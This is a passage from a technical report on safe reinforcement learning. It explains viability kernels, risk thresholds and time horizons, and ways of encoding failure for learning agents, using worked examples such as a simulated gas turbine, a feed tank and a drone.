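$$K_{n+1} = \{s \in K_n : \text{for some } a, \; P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ only if } s' \in K_n\}.$$

If the state space $S$ is finite, the process must end, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) bounds the number of rounds by $|S|$ and supports this bound with a lemma in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

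Each intermediate set $K_n$ contains the states from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure for $n$ steps. If transitions are deterministic, a state deleted in round 5 is one from which the agent can avoid failure for four steps but not five. The number of rounds that delete at least one state is then the longest possible delay between failure becoming inevitable and failure happening. The algorithm can therefore give the upper bound on this delay that Thomas and colleagues need to set their failure penalty.

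Heim and colleagues illustrate the kernel with a spaceship hovering above the ground. The example has five states, numbered from the top down, and state 5 is a crash, so $F = \{5\}$. Gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step the ship can use one of two levels of thrust or none.

The algorithm starts with states 1 to 4. In state 4, gravity is so strong that every action leads to a crash, so the algorithm deletes state 4 in the first round. It keeps state 3 because one action keeps the ship there, and it keeps states 1 and 2 because they also have actions that avoid state 4. It deletes nothing in the second round, so the kernel is $\{1, 2, 3\}$ and state 4 is irrecoverable.

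State 3 is viable but not returnable, because the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2. Only one of the three actions in state 3 is viable, so a pilot choosing at random would leave the kernel with probability 2/3 at each step. Heim and colleagues therefore measure how safe a state is by counting its viable actions.

To get these counts, the analyst has to keep the viable state–action pairs as well as the states. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) run the elimination on pairs. They delete each pair that leads outside the current set of states, then delete each state that has no pairs left. They applied this to two simple models of a running animal or robot. The action is the angle of the leg at landing, and failure means hitting the ground or reversing direction. One model has a straight spring for a leg, and the other has a jointed leg with a spring in the joint.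 The kernel alone does not distinguish the models, because both have the same viable states, but the jointed leg has many more viable pairs and so tolerates more imprecise control.

In those models, nearly every step that avoided an immediate fall was also viable. Some systems have no irrecoverable states, and for them the one-step rule from the start of this section is enough. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) relies on this to protect an agent's safe behaviour on one task while it learns another. It labels an action unsafe if that action could cause a failure in the next step, and assumes that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one.

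That assumption holds exactly when the algorithm's first round deletes nothing, so the analyst can check it by running one round. It is plausible in Frozen Lake, one of their test problems, where an agent crosses an icy grid with holes and can turn away from any hole. On a 4-by-4 grid, ordinary retraining left the agent safe in only 10% of runs on the original task, while SAFEADAPT kept it safe in all of them. On the walkway or the spaceship, the assumption is false in state 4.

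### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

The kernel divides safe states into two groups. Hans and colleagues wanted an agent to explore an industrial plant without damaging it, so they also needed to know where a single wrong action could be disastrous. They label actions as well as states, and use "fatal" for transitions and actions only:

| Label | Action | State |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Could cause a transition with a reward below the threshold $\tau$ | (not used) |
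| Supercritical | Could lead to a supercritical state | No policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition |
| Critical | Not fatal or supercritical, but could lead to a critical state | Not supercritical, but has at least one fatal or supercritical action |
| Safe | None of the above | None of the above |

Critical states are viable states with an action that could lead outside the kernel. Once the analyst has the kernel, they can find these states in one more pass.

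The elimination algorithm needs a yes-or-no failure test, but Hans and colleagues define failure by a reward threshold. They find the supercritical states with a modified Bellman equation. The ordinary equation, which underlies most of reinforcement learning, relates the value of an action to the reward it earns now and the value of what follows. Their version tracks the lowest reward still to come:

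$$Q^*_{\min}(s, a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big[R^a_{s,s'},\; \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s', a')\Big].$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. For each possible next state $s'$, the agent takes the lower of this reward and the best guarantee it can get from $s'$ onward. The minimum of these values over all $s'$ is the highest lower bound on each future reward that the agent can guarantee if it takes $a$ in $s$. A state is supercritical if this bound is below $\tau$ for every action.

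The equation has no discount factor, so a fatal transition a thousand steps away counts as much as one in the next step. One solution also works for every threshold, whereas the elimination algorithm must be rerun whenever $F$ changes.

Hans and colleagues mention that the solution has to be "non-trivial". For example, if no reward in the model is below −10, setting $Q^*_{\min}$ to −10 everywhere satisfies the equation but gives no information about the system. To avoid this, the calculation should start from values at least as high as the largest reward and work downward. The elimination algorithm likewise starts with all the safe states, because the empty set also satisfies its stopping condition.

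### The gas turbine by hand

Hans and colleagues' simulated gas turbine is simple enough to work out on paper. Its state is the fuel level $f$ and the humming $h$. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05, within the range 0 to 0.95. If the new fuel level is $f'$, the new humming and the reward are

$$h' = \max\left(2f'h,\; \frac{f'}{5}\right), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

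More fuel earns more reward, and humming reduces it. A transition is fatal if $r < -1$. The reward depends only on the new state, so the analyst can turn this rule into a failure set:

$$F = \left\{(f, h) : h > \frac{f}{5} + 5\sqrt{4f^2 + 1}\right\}.$$

The limit on humming is about 9.16 at fuel 0.75 and 7.17 at fuel 0.50.

Suppose the turbine is running at fuel 0.75. Apart from a small minimum level, each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level. The humming therefore grows above fuel 0.50, stays constant at 0.50 and shrinks below it. To bring it down, the agent has to get the fuel to 0.50 first. The fastest cut passes through 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, which multiplies the humming by

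$$1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \times 1.1 = 2.4024.$$

The step to 0.50 then leaves it unchanged. The humming must not exceed 7.171 on arrival, so it can be at most $7.171 / 2.4024$, or about 2.985, at the start.

The table shows the fastest cut from two starting states, one on each side of this limit. The rewards in the first row are for entering the starting state.

| Step | Fuel | Limit on humming | Humming, from 3.0 | Reward | Humming, from 2.9 | Reward |
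|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 9.16 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 2.90 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 8.74 | 4.20 | 1.30 | 4.06 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 8.33 | 5.46 | 0.55 | 5.28 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 7.93 | 6.55 | −0.21 | 6.33 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 7.54 | 7.21 | −0.80 | 6.97 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 7.17 | 7.21 | −1.02 (fatal) | 6.97 | −0.89 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 6.82 | | | 6.27 | −0.72 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 6.48 | | | 5.02 | −0.33 |

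From a humming of 2.9, the turbine comes close to the threshold and then recovers, but from 3.0 it fails at the fifth step. The reward does not indicate the coming failure. The agent earns about 1.93 for entering a state from which failure is unavoidable, more than the 1.166 per step that the best possible policy averages.

A slower cut does not help. If the fuel never reaches 0.50, every step multiplies the humming by at least 1.1, and it eventually exceeds any limit. If the fuel does reach 0.50, it must pass through the same four levels, because it moves only 0.05 at a time. Those four steps multiply the humming by 2.4024, and any extra step above 0.50 increases it further. The fastest cut therefore reaches 0.50 with the least humming. Holding the fuel at 0.75 for one step multiplies the humming by 1.5 and lowers the starting limit from 2.985 to 1.99.

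The same arithmetic gives the boundary between safe and critical states. Raising the fuel from 0.75 to 0.80 multiplies the humming by 1.6, and the limit for recovery at 0.80 is 1.99. A state with fuel at 0.75 is therefore safe by Hans and colleagues' definition up to a humming of about 1.24, and critical from there to 2.985. At a humming of 1.4, raising the fuel is supercritical, keeping it the same is critical, and lowering it is safe.

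The minimum-reward equation assigns −0.89 to the state with humming 2.9 and −1.02 to the state with humming 3.0, the lowest rewards in their columns. A more cautious threshold of −0.5 would lower the humming limit at fuel 0.75 from 2.985 to about 2.59.

In this failure set, the humming limit depends on fuel, which is hard to defend. Starting from a humming of 3.0, the turbine reaches 7.21 at step 4 without failing, then fails at step 5 with the same humming. Only the fuel has changed, and with it the reward for power output. At fuel 0.95, humming could reach 10.9 before a transition became fatal. If humming causes the damage, a fixed limit would make more sense. With a limit of 7.17 at every fuel level, the boundary at fuel 0.75 would still be about 2.985.

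### Other ways to divide the states

Several later schemes also divide states into three groups, but with different boundaries. The table applies two of them to the turbine at fuel 0.75. The first, from Sue and colleagues, uses the same division as Thomas and colleagues. The second, the catastrophe MDP, comes from theoretical work on agents that can hand decisions to a human adviser. It divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt.

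| Humming | Term used here | Hans and colleagues | Sue and colleagues | Catastrophe MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.24 | Viable | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1.24 to 2.985 | Viable | Critical | Safe | Dangerous |
| 2.985 to 9.16 | Irrecoverable | Supercritical | Irrecoverable | Corrupt |
| Above 9.16 | Failure | Supercritical | Unsafe | Corrupt |

Sue and colleagues define an irrecoverable state as one from which every sequence of actions leads to failure, which works because their systems are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the definition has to refer to policies, which can react to what happens. Suppose a gust will push a drone toward a tree on its left or one on its right, and the drone then has to steer the other way. A policy that waits to see which way the gust blows will always save the drone, but no sequence of actions fixed in advance is certain to save it. *To Throw a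 Stone with Six Birds* likewise stresses that the choice of action in the kernel can depend on the current state.

In a catastrophe MDP, a state is "dangerous" if a catastrophe is impending but the agent can still prevent it. A mitigation policy takes only actions that are certain to keep the agent safe when it is in a safe state, and only actions with no chance of leading to a corrupt state when it is in a dangerous one. The policy is proper if it eventually returns the agent from every dangerous state to a safe one with probability 1. Because the agent cannot return to safety from an irrecoverable state, such a state must be classed as "corrupt", along with the failures themselves. The dangerous states correspond more closely to Hans and colleagues' critical states, from which a safe policy must also return in a finite number of steps.

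Unlike Hans and colleagues, the theory then assumes that something may go wrong in a dangerous state with a small probability $\delta$ at every step, whatever the agent does. If the agent needs $T$ steps on average to reach safety, the total risk is at most about $\delta T$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 20$, it is at most about 2%. This assumption suits systems in which waiting is itself a risk, but it means that a dangerous state is no longer viable in the strict sense.

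*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines the feasible set of a policy as the states from which that policy stays safe forever. The kernel contains the feasible set of every policy. On the turbine, a policy that always keeps the fuel at 0.75 has no feasible states at that fuel level, because the humming keeps growing. One of the backup controllers that Hans and colleagues used lowers the fuel whenever it is above 0.4 and raises it otherwise. From high fuel it makes the fastest possible cut, so its feasible set is the whole kernel.

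The distinction matters when an agent depends on an imperfect backup policy. Hans and colleagues also tried a backup policy learned from 324 recorded transitions. It was worse at recovering, so the agent treated some actions as unsafe earlier than necessary and explored a smaller area. A controller's failure from some state therefore does not prove that the state is irrecoverable, because a better controller might have avoided failure.

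Hao and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state. This requirement is weak, because a driving policy that is safe only when the car starts parked would meet it. In this report, a safe policy must be safe from every viable state, which is a much stricter requirement.

### What the calculation assumes

The kernel is accurate only if the model is. The first assumption is that the analyst knows which next states each action can lead to. The algorithm does not use the probabilities of these transitions, so it is easier to apply when the analyst knows what can go wrong but not how often. However, it treats a transition with a one-in-a-billion chance the same as one with a 50% chance. If every action in every state had a tiny chance of causing a failure, the algorithm would delete every state.

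Transition errors can grow quickly over several steps. Suppose the turbine's humming grows 5% faster per step than the model predicts. By the fifth step the error has compounded to about 28%, and the true limit at fuel 0.75 is 2.34 instead of 2.985. Every state between those values is irrecoverable, but the model classifies it as viable. It is less dangerous if the humming grows more slowly than predicted, because the calculated kernel is then too small and the agent gives up some useful states without adding risk.

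The list of actions must be correct too. If the real fuel valve can move only 0.025 per step, the turbine spends twice as long above fuel 0.50, and the limit at 0.75 drops to about 1.01. Leaving out an action has the opposite effect, so a kernel computed for a car that can brake but not steer will count states as irrecoverable even if the driver could swerve to safety. The available actions can also depend on the state. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* includes a budget in the state and gives each action a cost, so an agent with little budget left may have fewer options. Similarly, a model of a drone that omits the battery level would overestimate what the drone can do when its battery is nearly empty.

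Hans and colleagues also require that a safe policy exists. By their definition the spaceship has none, because state 3 is critical and the ship cannot return from it to a safe state. The ship can still stay in state 3 forever without crashing, so the kernel is not empty. An empty kernel is worse, because then no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from any state, and training cannot produce a safe agent. Suppose the turbine's operator needs a certain output and forbids any fuel level below 0.55. The humming then grows by at least 10% per step whatever the agent does, so every state is irrecoverable. A short test would not reveal this, because a turbine that starts at the lowest humming and fuel 0.55 can run for 44 steps before it fails at the 45th.

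If the kernel is empty, the analyst has to change something other than the policy. In this case, the operator could allow less fuel, or the engineers could reduce the humming. If the problem is a small but unavoidable chance of failure, the analyst can instead set a limit on risk. Narrowing $F$ would also bring states back into the kernel, but this is justified only if the states removed from $F$ did not really represent damage.

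Finally, the kernel's guarantee holds only if the agent starts inside it. Training often begins each run in a random state, which can distort the results if some of those states are outside the kernel. If the turbine starts at fuel 0.75 with a humming chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 4, about a quarter of the runs will fail whatever the agent has learned. The analyst should exclude those runs when judging the policy, but also find out whether the real system could start in such states.

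Hans and colleagues require the agent to start in a safe state, not merely a viable one. This stricter condition is sensible for an agent that is still exploring. At fuel 0.75 and humming 2.9, for example, the turbine can recover only if the agent lowers the fuel immediately.

Outside the kernel, the agent cannot avoid failure, so the kernel does not distinguish between its actions. The minimum-reward equation can still help it choose a less severe failure. At fuel 0.75 and humming 3.0, for example, cutting the fuel as fast as possible limits the worst reward to −1.02, while keeping it at 0.75 leads to a reward of −1.73 at the third step and worse after that.

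### The cost of more dimensions

The elimination algorithm visits every state, which is a problem when the state consists of several continuous variables. The usual approach is to place a grid over them and treat each grid point as a state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the resulting numbers for 101 points per variable:

| State variables | Grid points |
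|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 4 | more than $10^8$ |
| 6 | more than $10^{12}$ |

With six variables, storing one number per point takes several terabytes. A robot arm usually needs two variables per joint, for position and velocity, so an arm with seven joints would need more than $10^{28}$ points. The number of actions also grows exponentially with the number of motors. If each of the seven motors has only five settings, the algorithm has to consider up to 78,125 actions at each point.

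Heim and Spröwitz used an 800 by 800 grid for their running models, which have only one state variable and one action. They consider gridding intractable in general, but note that faster methods for special classes of systems can handle 6 to 10 dimensions. For larger systems, engineers often compute the kernel for a simplified model and add a controller that makes the real system follow that model. The analyst then has to bound how far the real system can stray from the simplified model, and leave a margin of at least that size inside the kernel's edge.

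A coarse grid can also give the wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* warns that a kernel computed on a finite grid may classify unsafe states as safe. Suppose the analyst rounds the turbine's humming to the nearest 0.5 after every step. From 3.0, the fastest cut now produces 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 6.5 and 6.5. The turbine appears to recover, although it fails in the exact calculation, because each rounding has lowered the humming slightly.

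Rounding up instead of to the nearest point fixes this for the turbine. More humming is never better for it, so rounding up can only make the calculation more cautious. The highest grid value that survives at fuel 0.75 is then 2.5, which is below the true limit of 2.985. In many systems, neither rounding direction is always cautious. A cart on a track, for example, may be in danger at either end. The method in the same work is designed for such systems. It overestimates the set of irrecoverable states at any grid resolution, so it never classifies an irrecoverable state as viable.

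The analyst may not need the whole kernel. Often the aim is to guard one existing controller with a filter that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest viable one. Massiani and colleagues prove that such a filter works perfectly as long as it allows the nearest viable action and blocks every unviable action that is at least as close to the controller's choice, even if it misclassifies every other action. In their test on a version of the spaceship with continuous heights and thrusts, a learned filter that underestimated the set of viable state–action pairs by 43% still chose actions that differed from the ideal ones by an average of 2% of the thrust range.

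## Setting a risk threshold and a time horizon when outcomes are random

For a drone in gusty wind, where every action carries some chance of a crash, the strict viability kernel may be empty. To divide the states usefully, the analyst has to decide how much risk is acceptable and over how many steps.

### Three meanings of "can avoid failure"

When outcomes are random, the claim that an agent can avoid failure from a state may mean that some policy

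- avoids failure in the worst case, whatever the environment does within the limits the analyst has assumed;
- avoids failure with probability one;
- avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) requires the agent to avoid damage with probability one. It rules out an action in a state if every later policy leaves a nonzero chance of damage. In a finite MDP, this gives the same answer as a worst-case analysis over every possible transition, because any route to failure has a finite number of steps and therefore a nonzero probability. (The paper uses $\mathcal{F}$ for the allowed transitions, the opposite of $F$ here.)

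Probabilistic and worst-case analyses can give different answers when disturbances are continuous. If gusts push a drone by a normally distributed distance, a tiny share of them is strong enough to blow it into a tree at any distance, so no state has a failure probability of exactly zero. An engineer who assumes that no gust moves the drone more than 0.5 m may still find states that are viable in the worst case, but this result holds only if that assumption is correct.

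Probability-one and worst-case criteria also differ for returnability. A robot waiting at a door that opens with probability 0.5 at each step will get through with probability one, but in the worst case it waits forever.

Eisele and colleagues use the criterion with a horizon and a tolerance. A state $s$ is viable if some policy satisfies

$$\Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \le T \mid s_0 = s) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

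Describing failure from non-viable states as unavoidable with high probability overstates what the viability criterion implies. With $\delta = 0.05$, a state from which the best policy survives 94% of the time is not viable. "Irrecoverable" is a misleading name for such a state, so an analyst who uses this criterion should report the risk as well as the label.

### Turning risk into a sum of costs

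Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, while risk is the probability of an event. Geibel and Wysotzki connect the two by adding an absorbing state $\eta$ to the model. The agent moves to $\eta$ one step after it reaches a failure state or finishes its task. The step from a failure state to $\eta$ costs 1, and every other step costs 0. A run therefore costs 1 in total if it fails and 0 if it does not, and the average of such a quantity is the probability of failure:

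$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Without $\eta$, an agent that stayed in a failure state could incur the cost again at every step. The agent incurs the cost on the step out of the failure state so that a run starting in failure also has a risk of 1.

Outside $F$, the risk of a state is the average risk of the next state. For the greedy policy in cell 3 of the walkway, this gives $\rho = 0.01 + 0.99\rho$, so $\rho = 1$. For a robot that stays in cell 2, it gives only $\rho = \rho$, which any number satisfies. The risk is the smallest non-negative solution. To find it, the analyst sets the risk to 1 in $F$ and 0 elsewhere, then applies the averaging rule repeatedly.

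Geibel and Wysotzki look for the highest-value policy whose risk is at most $\omega$ in every state of a chosen set. The set must exclude irrecoverable states such as cell 4, because otherwise no policy qualifies. Their algorithm maximises $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which minimises the risk and shows whether the limit is attainable, and then raises $\xi$ until the risk exceeds $\omega$.

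### The feed tank

The algorithm was tested on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best with a steady flow of 0.8, so the reward at each step is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8. The inflow is random. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05. The tank level starts at 0.4, and failure means leaving the range 0.25 to 0.75.

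A controller that always chose 0.8 would earn the highest possible reward. But because the inflow is heavy at first, the level would average 0.74 after four steps and would be over the limit about 30% of the time. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm designed to avoid bad returns. It chose 0.8 at every risk setting, because that policy's return never varies and is the highest possible.

The table shows the total squared deviation (lower is better) under two limits on risk. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs.

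| Controller | $\omega = 0.2$ | $\omega = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, measures the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, fixed schedule of outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Earlier analytical method, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |

The first controller's advantage comes partly from measuring the level, which the analytical method does not use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser risk limit and worse at the stricter one. Halving the permitted risk increased the deviation by a factor of 2.6 to 6.

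In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within bounds. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so it could not have met a limit of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that adding state variables, such as the inflow rates, would lower this risk. An analyst who cannot meet a limit should therefore check whether the controller lacks information before concluding that the plant is too dangerous.

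### How the division depends on the policy, the limit and the horizon

Imagine a drone with a 0.001 chance of crashing per step in open air and a 0.01 chance among trees. It can leave the trees in one step.

| Start | Policy | Risk over 30 steps | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | Stay there | 3.0% | 63% |
| Trees | Leave at once | 3.8% | 64% |
| Trees | Stay there | 26% | over 99.9% |

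Over 30 steps, the drone among the trees has a risk of about 0.04 if it leaves at once, so its state is viable with a risk limit of 0.05 but not 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, neither starting point is viable even with a limit of 0.5.

Fewer states may be acceptable under the agent's actual policy than under the best one, as with the feasible sets of Hao and colleagues. If the drone stays among the trees, its starting state exceeds the 0.05 risk limit even though that state is viable.

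Geibel and Wysotzki compared two policies in a small grid world where 11 of the 36 cells are failures and moves do not go as intended 21% of the time. The policy with the lowest risk met a risk limit of 0.13 from all 25 other cells, while the policy with the highest value exceeded it from two of them. The lowest-risk policy's average value was only slightly lower, at 0.442 compared with 0.46.

To find the viable states for a given horizon, the analyst can work backward one step at a time. Let $U_n(s)$ be the highest probability of surviving $n$ steps from $s$. It is 0 in $F$. Elsewhere $U_0(s) = 1$ and

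$$U_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U_n(s').$$

A state is viable if $U_T(s) \ge 1 - \delta$. The policy that achieves this probability may need the number of remaining steps as an input, because the best action can depend on it.

### Why the horizon has to be finite

If every action in every state has at least a chance $\varepsilon > 0$ of causing failure, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^T$. This approaches zero as $T$ grows, so no state is viable forever under any limit on the probability of failure below 1. Eisele and colleagues use a finite horizon because the random disturbances in their model have no upper bound. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) also note in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless some policy can avoid failure with probability one.

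An infinite horizon still makes sense if the chance of a crash falls quickly enough over time. For example, if that chance is 0.01 on the first step and halves at each later step, the total risk never exceeds 0.02. The feed tank needs no separate horizon because its runs end after 16 steps.

The horizon should cover the whole period for which people rely on the agent, such as a flight or the time between inspections. Repeating a short test can't replace using the full horizon, because small risks add up, as they do for the delivery robot that cuts through a crowd on every trip. For the drone's risk of crashing to stay at 0.05 over 1,000 steps, its chance of crashing at each step would have to be about 0.00005.

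*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to spread a risk limit $\delta$ over a run. A run from step 0 to step $T$ has $T + 1$ states, so each gets a share of $\delta / (T + 1)$. If the expected number of failure states in the run is at most $\delta$, the probability of entering at least one is also at most $\delta$. Limiting the expected number can be too strict when the run continues after a failure. For example, a policy might fail with probability 0.01 and then spend ten steps in failure. Its expected number of failure states is 0.1, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 even though its probability of failure is only 0.01.

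### What discounting does to risk

Learning algorithms usually discount later costs, partly because this helps them converge. A discounted risk multiplies a failure at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$\rho_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right] \le \rho^\pi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure that is certain to happen at step 500 has a discounted risk of 0.0066, so a limit of 0.01 would allow it.

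The discounted risk is also a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki explain that $1 - \gamma$ can be interpreted as the chance that the run ends at each step for some unrelated reason, which makes the discounted risk the probability of failing before the run ends. Eisele and colleagues use this idea to set their horizon, which averages $1/(1 - \gamma)$ steps, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This works well for tasks that end at random, but poorly for a task that always lasts 500 steps.

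Mestres and colleagues calculate how much protection is lost. If a policy meets the discounted version of their budget, its true risk is at most $\kappa\delta$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

Their humanoid robot makes 500 decisions in a ten-second run, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 1.3 with $\gamma = 0.999$ and about 30 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees a true risk of at most 0.065 with $\gamma = 0.999$, but guarantees nothing with $\gamma = 0.99$ because the bound exceeds 1. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee, but makes the limit 30 times stricter when $\gamma = 0.99$.

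Geibel and Wysotzki suggest the simpler compromise of training with the discounted risk but comparing the undiscounted risk with the threshold $\omega$. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as training with the undiscounted risk.

### When the policy defines its own safe set

Some methods call a state safe if the risk of following the current policy from that state is at most a threshold $\theta$. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that training can then cycle between policies, because the current policy determines which actions seem safe and those actions determine the next policy.

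The example has two ordinary states side by side, with a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. In the left-hand state, the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7; otherwise it moves the opposite way. From the right-hand state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the left-hand state. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers to go left, which tends to end the run sooner. The threshold is 0.85.

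| Current policy | Risk of going left now | Risk of going right now | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |
| Left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right |

The risk of 0.82 assumes that the agent goes left once and then right on every later visit. Going left therefore seems acceptable, but when the agent's policy is to go left on every visit, the risk rises to 0.89. The agent then switches back to going right, and the cycle repeats.

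A threshold of 0.85 is far too high for most safety work, but the same problem occurs on the walkway at 0.05. Under the cautious policy, a single step of work in cell 3 has a risk of 0.01, so the learner allows it. If the policy depends only on the cell, the agent then works there at every step, which has a risk of 1, so the learner forbids it again.

A simple remedy is to forbid an action permanently once it has failed a check. In the two-state example, the agent then settles on going right. But risk estimates are often wrong early in training, so this rule could also ban good actions. Lee and colleagues therefore order the checks by horizon. The risk of failing in the next step does not depend on the policy, so they check that first. They use the resulting policy to estimate the risk over two steps, and continue up to $N$ steps. An action is allowed only if it passes every check. Because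 the set of allowed actions can only shrink, it eventually stops changing.

One experiment compared the two approaches on a grid with a cliff, where half of all moves go in a random direction. For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, ordinary value iteration wrongly rated its policy as safe, and its estimates did not settle. The method with repeated checks had neither problem, but its limit on risk covers only the 15 steps of its horizon.

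The remedy reduces the reward the robot can earn. On the walkway, it forbids all work in cell 3, although a robot that worked there for five steps and then left would have a risk of only 4.9%. To do that, the robot would have to count its steps. Alternatively, it could stay with a probability of up to 0.84 at each step. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the best policies under a risk limit generally depend on time or chance. Lee and colleagues rule out random choices because they want people to be able to explain what the agent does.

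### The long-run decay of survival

If a policy eventually fails from everywhere, its risk over an endless horizon is 1 in every state and cannot rank them. Jang and colleagues instead measure how fast the probability of survival falls. Let $Z_t(s)$ be the probability that a policy starting in $s$ has not failed after $t$ steps. For large $t$,

$$Z_t(s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\lambda^t.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of surviving runs that survive one more step in the long run, and it is the same for every starting state. The function $\varphi$ compares starting states, with higher values for safer ones. Mathematically, they are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the linear operator that turns $Z_t$ into $Z_{t+1}$. (EigenSafe writes $\gamma$ for the eigenvalue, which has nothing to do with discounting.)

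If the drone in the earlier example enters the trees with probability 0.1 per step and leaves them with probability 0.5, then $\lambda$ is about 0.9975. In the long run, about 0.25% of the surviving drones crash at each step. The value of $\varphi$ is 1.5% lower among the trees than in open air.

The approximation assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before failing, which is not true on the walkway. If the policy is to work in both cell 2 and cell 3, a robot in cell 2 survives forever, so $\lambda = 1$, the best possible score, but a robot that starts in cell 3 is certain to fall. An analyst should therefore check $\varphi$ as well as $\lambda$, because $\varphi$ is zero in cell 3.

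Jang and colleagues used a learned version of $\varphi$ that also depends on the action to help a robot arm pour almonds into a pan. At each step, a policy trained on demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the learned function ranked them. Higher-ranked actions generally led to fewer spills and collisions, but the top-ranked action did worse than expected from this trend. They attribute this to actions unlike those in the training data. The tenth-ranked action gave the best results. They ran only 20 trials per setting.

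EigenSafe needs a failure set as an input, so someone must label the spills and collisions before training. It scores a policy and the states under that policy. To divide the states with $\varphi$, the analyst would have to choose a cutoff, and the division would change whenever the policy changed.

### Regions that a policy seldom leaves

In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz take a fixed policy and look for the smallest set of states that a run of $H$ steps leaves with at most a given probability. They call this set a SafeZone and do not use a failure set. A run escapes if any of its states lies outside the zone.

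A SafeZone contains the states a policy usually visits, and some of them may be unsafe. On the walkway, a robot that starts in cell 3 and keeps working there slides off in 95% of 300-step runs. The smallest SafeZone with an escape probability of at most 10% is cells 3, 4 and 5, which include the bottom of the drop but not the two safest cells.

The zone can still reduce the analyst's work. If the analyst checks every state in the zone and finds no failures, the policy's risk over $H$ steps cannot exceed the escape probability. An operator can also treat leaving the zone as a warning, although many states outside it may be harmless.

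Finding the smallest zone is NP-hard, even when the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the run lasts only two steps. Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that samples runs and favours those that add few new states. With high probability, both the size of its zone and the escape probability are at most slightly more than twice their targets. In a test on a 30-by-30 grid, 250 of the 900 cells were enough to contain over 80% of runs. A simpler greedy method with 60 cells chose a disconnected set that contained no complete run.

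An escape probability of nearly 20% would be a very weak bound on risk. An analyst who needs a limit of 1% would have to enlarge the zone until at least 99% of runs stayed inside, and check each added state for failures.

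## Representing failure for the learning algorithm: terminal states, penalties and cost limits

Most learning algorithms receive rewards, sometimes costs, and a flag that marks the end of an episode, but not the failure set $F$, so the analyst has to express it through these signals. A poor encoding can make failure look harmless or even like the most rewarding option.

### Ending the episode or letting it continue

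A terminal state ends the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual convention, which treats the end as an absorbing state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

Modelling failure as an absorbing state assumes that nobody repairs the damage. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so its discounted return is 100. It loses all 100 if a fall ends the episode, but only about 39.5 if a crew gets it working again after 50 steps. The risk of falling is the same in both models, but the learner has less reason to avoid it when repairs are possible. *Safe Value Functions* notes that the penalty for failure has to be larger when the agent can collect reward afterwards. In this example, the penalty would have to be about 60.5 larger to make a fall as bad as one that ends the episode.

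The episode should end at failure only if the real system would stop there too.

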